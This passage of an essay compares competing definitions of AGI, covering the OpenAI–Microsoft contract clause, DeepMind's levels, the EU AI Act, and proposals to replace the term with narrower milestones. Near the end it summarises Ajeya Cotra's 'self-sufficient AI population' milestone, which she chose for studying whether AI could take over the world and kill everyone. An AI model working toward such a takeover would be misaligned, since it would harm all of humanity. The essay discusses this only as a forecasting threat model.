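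In a **goal lottery**, luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit of its own. The reported profit test in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement is a clear example, since its threshold depended on what OpenAI had promised its early investors. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors propose more specific goals as a remedy, but a specific goal can be just as badly chosen as a vague one, although its faults are easier to see. They criticise researchers for chasing top scores on benchmarks, and are sceptical of Chollet's ARC puzzles for this reason, even though a benchmark is about as specific as a goal can be.

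**Generality debt** builds up when researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. One list gives eight meanings of "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and success on tasks it did not meet in training. DeepMind's levels have this kind of debt because they leave open what share of tasks a system must pass. That did little harm while the best models were Emerging at nearly everything, but it became a serious gap when models were superb at mathematics and poor at remembering.

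**Normalized exclusion** means leaving communities and academic disciplines out of the choice of goals. Evidence of it is mixed. Economists, lawmakers and campaigners have written their own definitions, and the scenario survey included 401 members of the public. But specialists wrote the scenarios, and the published terms show no plan to include translators or nurses on the panel that would have verified AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft.

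The remaining trap is **presuming value-neutrality**, which means treating a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Three of the co-authors had examined this trap in detail the year before.

### The value choices inside a definition

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note that calling something "intelligent" both describes and praises it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. They find such decisions throughout the definitions of AGI.

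OpenAI's definition counts "economically valuable" work. If that means paid work, caring for an old man counts when a care home employee does it, but not when his daughter does it unpaid. DeepMind's definition leaves out physical tasks, while a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Most tests examine one system at a time, although people usually solve hard problems together. Most definitions also treat intelligence as skill in reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. A definition that included judging which goals are worthwhile might encourage developers to build machines that could refuse a bad instruction.

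DeepMind's researchers wanted one language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rightly reply that the best language for one purpose may not be the best for another. Hacking might count for 1% of the score in a standard for measuring progress, because it is a small part of what people do, but 30% in a standard for assessing risk.

However, a definition can involve values and still be useful. A government that sets a poverty line has to decide what people need, but once it has, anyone can count the people below the line. A more precise definition also makes its value choices easier to see. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call OpenAI's definition perhaps the most explicit about its values, and critics can attack its emphasis on economic value because the definition states it openly. A speaker who uses "AGI" without defining it still makes such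 choices or leaves them to listeners.

### Who controls a vague word

Eisenberg acknowledged that ambiguity helps to preserve privileged positions, and Evans reports that other scholars criticised him for neglecting power. Vague statements are also easy to disown. Evans mentions Eisenberg's example of Oliver North, the American officer who used "plausible denial" when testifying to Congress in the 1980s.

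Vagueness may also leave interpretation to whoever is in charge. Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a 1996 study by A. Markham of a small design company whose managers communicated ambiguously. Unclear directions in theory leave room for many points of view, but employees may not feel free to express theirs to someone with authority over them.

Investors have more power than employees, but vagueness can work against them too. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a broad promise attracts many kinds of backer and can survive disappointment, because its promoters can reinterpret it. A promise about a narrowly defined product, such as insulin, is much harder to reinterpret when it fails. Continued investment in AGI is therefore weak evidence that earlier promises were kept. This doesn't show that AGI is an empty promise, since a vague prediction can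 also come true.

The OpenAI–Microsoft clause gave OpenAI's board the first say over what "AGI" meant, but this control was limited because using it would have put Microsoft's investment at risk.

### Agendas, money and scores

In many of these cases, vague definitions helped people set an agenda but failed when money, legal duties or a forecast's score depended on whether the milestone had been reached. Open Philanthropy could use a rough historical comparison to choose a cause. But OpenAI and Microsoft had to renegotiate the AGI clause in their contract, and nobody can score a forecast of "AGI by 2030" without first choosing a definition.

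But vague definitions can also fail at the agenda-setting stage, as when people confuse "transformative AI" with the "fourth industrial revolution". Someone who expects a change as large as factory automation has much less reason to fund work on AI risk than someone who expects one as large as the adoption of farming.

Precise definitions can fail when the stakes are high. The reported profit test used a specific figure, but a system's profits depend on its competitors as well as its abilities. Grace's survey defined its two milestones carefully and still produced dates 69 years apart, partly because of how the questions were asked.

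The most important exception is the EU's AI Act. Its phrase "significant generality" is about as vague as most definitions of AGI, and companies can be liable for fines if their models meet it. But the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published a numerical guideline for interpreting the phrase in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began. OpenAI and Microsoft had nothing similar. OpenAI's board had an interest in the outcome, and the companies never published the criteria their later panel would use.

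*The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) found a similar contrast within one cooperative. Ambiguous job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and caused a crisis. But ambiguous bylaws helped, because members could reinterpret the cooperative's goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent. Both documents were rules, so the simple pattern doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that members could discuss the bylaws and agree on a new reading, whereas a person with an unclear job has to decide what to do each day.

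These exceptions suggest that a vague definition can work even when a lot depends on it, provided that someone the parties accept can make it precise before they need a decision. The Sanders–Casar bill does badly by this standard because courts would have to interpret "could lead to" superintelligence after a prosecution had begun, when it would be too late for the developer to change the system. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does better because a majority of the panel decides whether AGI exists, although forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion too.

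This rule is based on a handful of cases, and the most favourable one is recent. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. If a company challenges a fine in court, the case could still show that "significant generality" is harder to apply than it now appears.

### The vague word or the precise assumption?

Some of the cooperation that people might credit to a vague term came from the precise assumptions they added to it. The 2025 conference was about "transformative AI", but readers can combine its results only where authors kept the shared assumption of a "country of geniuses". Benjamin Jones and Restrepo, for example, assumed different levels of ability. Respondents to the scenario survey did not need the word "AGI".

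The vague term helped earlier, by attracting people and money. Open Philanthropy chose AI as a cause partly because of a loose comparison to the industrial revolution. Years later it gave a grant for the scenario survey, which used much more detailed descriptions. A funder with no broad idea of why AI mattered might never have paid for that survey.

Stix and Maas recommend agreements that are specific about what to do and leave the reasons open. The statement "We Must Act Now" did almost the opposite, because its signatories agreed on a broad reason for concern but named no policy for steering AI. Cochrane and Acemoglu could therefore argue about it without knowing what policy they would be voting for.

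Suppose 900 out of 1,000 economists would sign the sentence "AI could transform the economy", and 150 would sign "AI will probably triple productivity growth by 2036". The vaguer sentence would attract much more attention, with six times as many signatures. But a finance minister planning a budget would learn more from knowing that 150 economists signed the specific sentence and 850 declined. Organisers could measure this trade-off by sending each version to a random half of the same group. If both versions got a similar number of signatures, the vague wording would have gained them very little.

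### Naming the definition at every use

The easiest remedy is for writers to say whose definition they mean, because this doesn't require everyone to agree on one. Shane Legg does something close to this when he gives separate dates for "Minimal AGI" and "Full AGI". If Huang had named a definition when he said that AGI had arrived, people could have checked his claim against test results.

Naming the definition behind a claim has two drawbacks. People drop qualifications in headlines and conversation, so "Legg expects Minimal AGI by 2028" soon becomes "Legg expects AGI by 2028". The named definition may also be unclear. For example, "AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it" leaves open which humans a system must outperform and whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages.

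### Standardising one definition

Under a single standard, "AGI" would mean the same thing everywhere, including in headlines. Testers could compare this year's systems with last year's, and lawmakers and contract drafters could cite the standard instead of writing their own definitions. DeepMind's researchers took the levels of driving automation as their model.

The driving levels also show the risks of a common measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research which found that these apparently technical categories promoted one vision of the future of transport, in which experts decide and cars drive themselves. They also point out that a common measure makes it easier for large institutions to automate decisions, and that the measure becomes harder to question once people organise their work around it. University rankings are an example.

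Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition decides when people can say "we have arrived", which can move share prices and trigger regulation. A country that imports its definition from an American company may have no say in this. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a public institution's ability to challenge such a definition, certify systems against it and revise it. That would prevent one company from controlling the standard, but if every country revised the definition, there would soon be several standards again.

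Standards work best when their users have the same purpose. Nearly everyone would find a standard test of whether a model remembers what it learned last week useful, but a standard definition of AGI would have to serve investors, safety regulators and labour economists, who need to know different things.

### Several narrower milestones

Toner would replace the term "AGI" with milestones chosen for their consequences. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly could talk about fully automated AI research, while someone worried about permanent mass unemployment could talk about AI that is as adaptable as people. She also suggests AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. These milestones could arrive many years apart, and each calls for a different response.

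Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast in 2020 when transformative AI would arrive, developed one such milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She asks when there will be a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, robots, factories and power stations that could keep running and multiplying if every human suddenly died. She thinks this is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

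Cotra's milestone requires actual factories and robots as well as ability. She considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate AI production very soon after it becomes possible, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She complains that people lose interest when they read phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", and that everyone interprets them differently. Someone who believes that AGI already exists may think her forecast is crazy, and she welcomes that reaction because it reveals a disagreement that the shared term had hidden.

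Even with narrower milestones, it can be unclear whether one has been reached. Cotra expects a period when people still do a few jobs in the AI industry and nobody knows whether machines could run the industry without them. A short list of milestones can also miss an important event. In Muehlhauser's example, narrow AI systems in nuclear command start an unintended war. This could happen before any of Toner's four milestones is reached, but it would count as transformative under Karnofsky's broad definition. A list is also harder to campaign on than a single word, since each milestone has its own date, experts and sceptics.

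### Dropping the word

Toner also thinks it's time to stop saying "AGI". Three people can now use the word and believe they are discussing the same thing when one means an existing chatbot with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation alone, and the third means a conscious artificial brain. Some important work doesn't need the term. The EU wrote its law without it, and Aguilera Briones notes that research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems can continue without it.

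Many company leaders have lost enthusiasm for the term AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was eager to say early in 2025 that AGI appeared imminent, but by August he was saying that the term wasn't useful. Gizmodo quotes Dario Amodei as saying he has "always disliked" the term, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, as calling it marketing "hypnosis".

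The word "superintelligence" may soon have the same problem, because people already use it for very different systems. Toner suggests it for AI far beyond today's, because that idea is still distant enough for its vagueness to be harmless. Altman's candidate definition, which Windows Central quotes, is a system that would make a better president, chief executive or head of a large laboratory than any person, even one helped by AI. The Sanders–Casar bill would apply the word to a system slightly better than people at most tasks.

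The public would also lose a way to hold companies to what they have said. In the same remarks, Altman proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence. He said "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018. The charter also promises to help a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. If the company's leaders can decide that AGI has already arrived, or that the term means nothing, nobody outside the company can tell when that promise applies.
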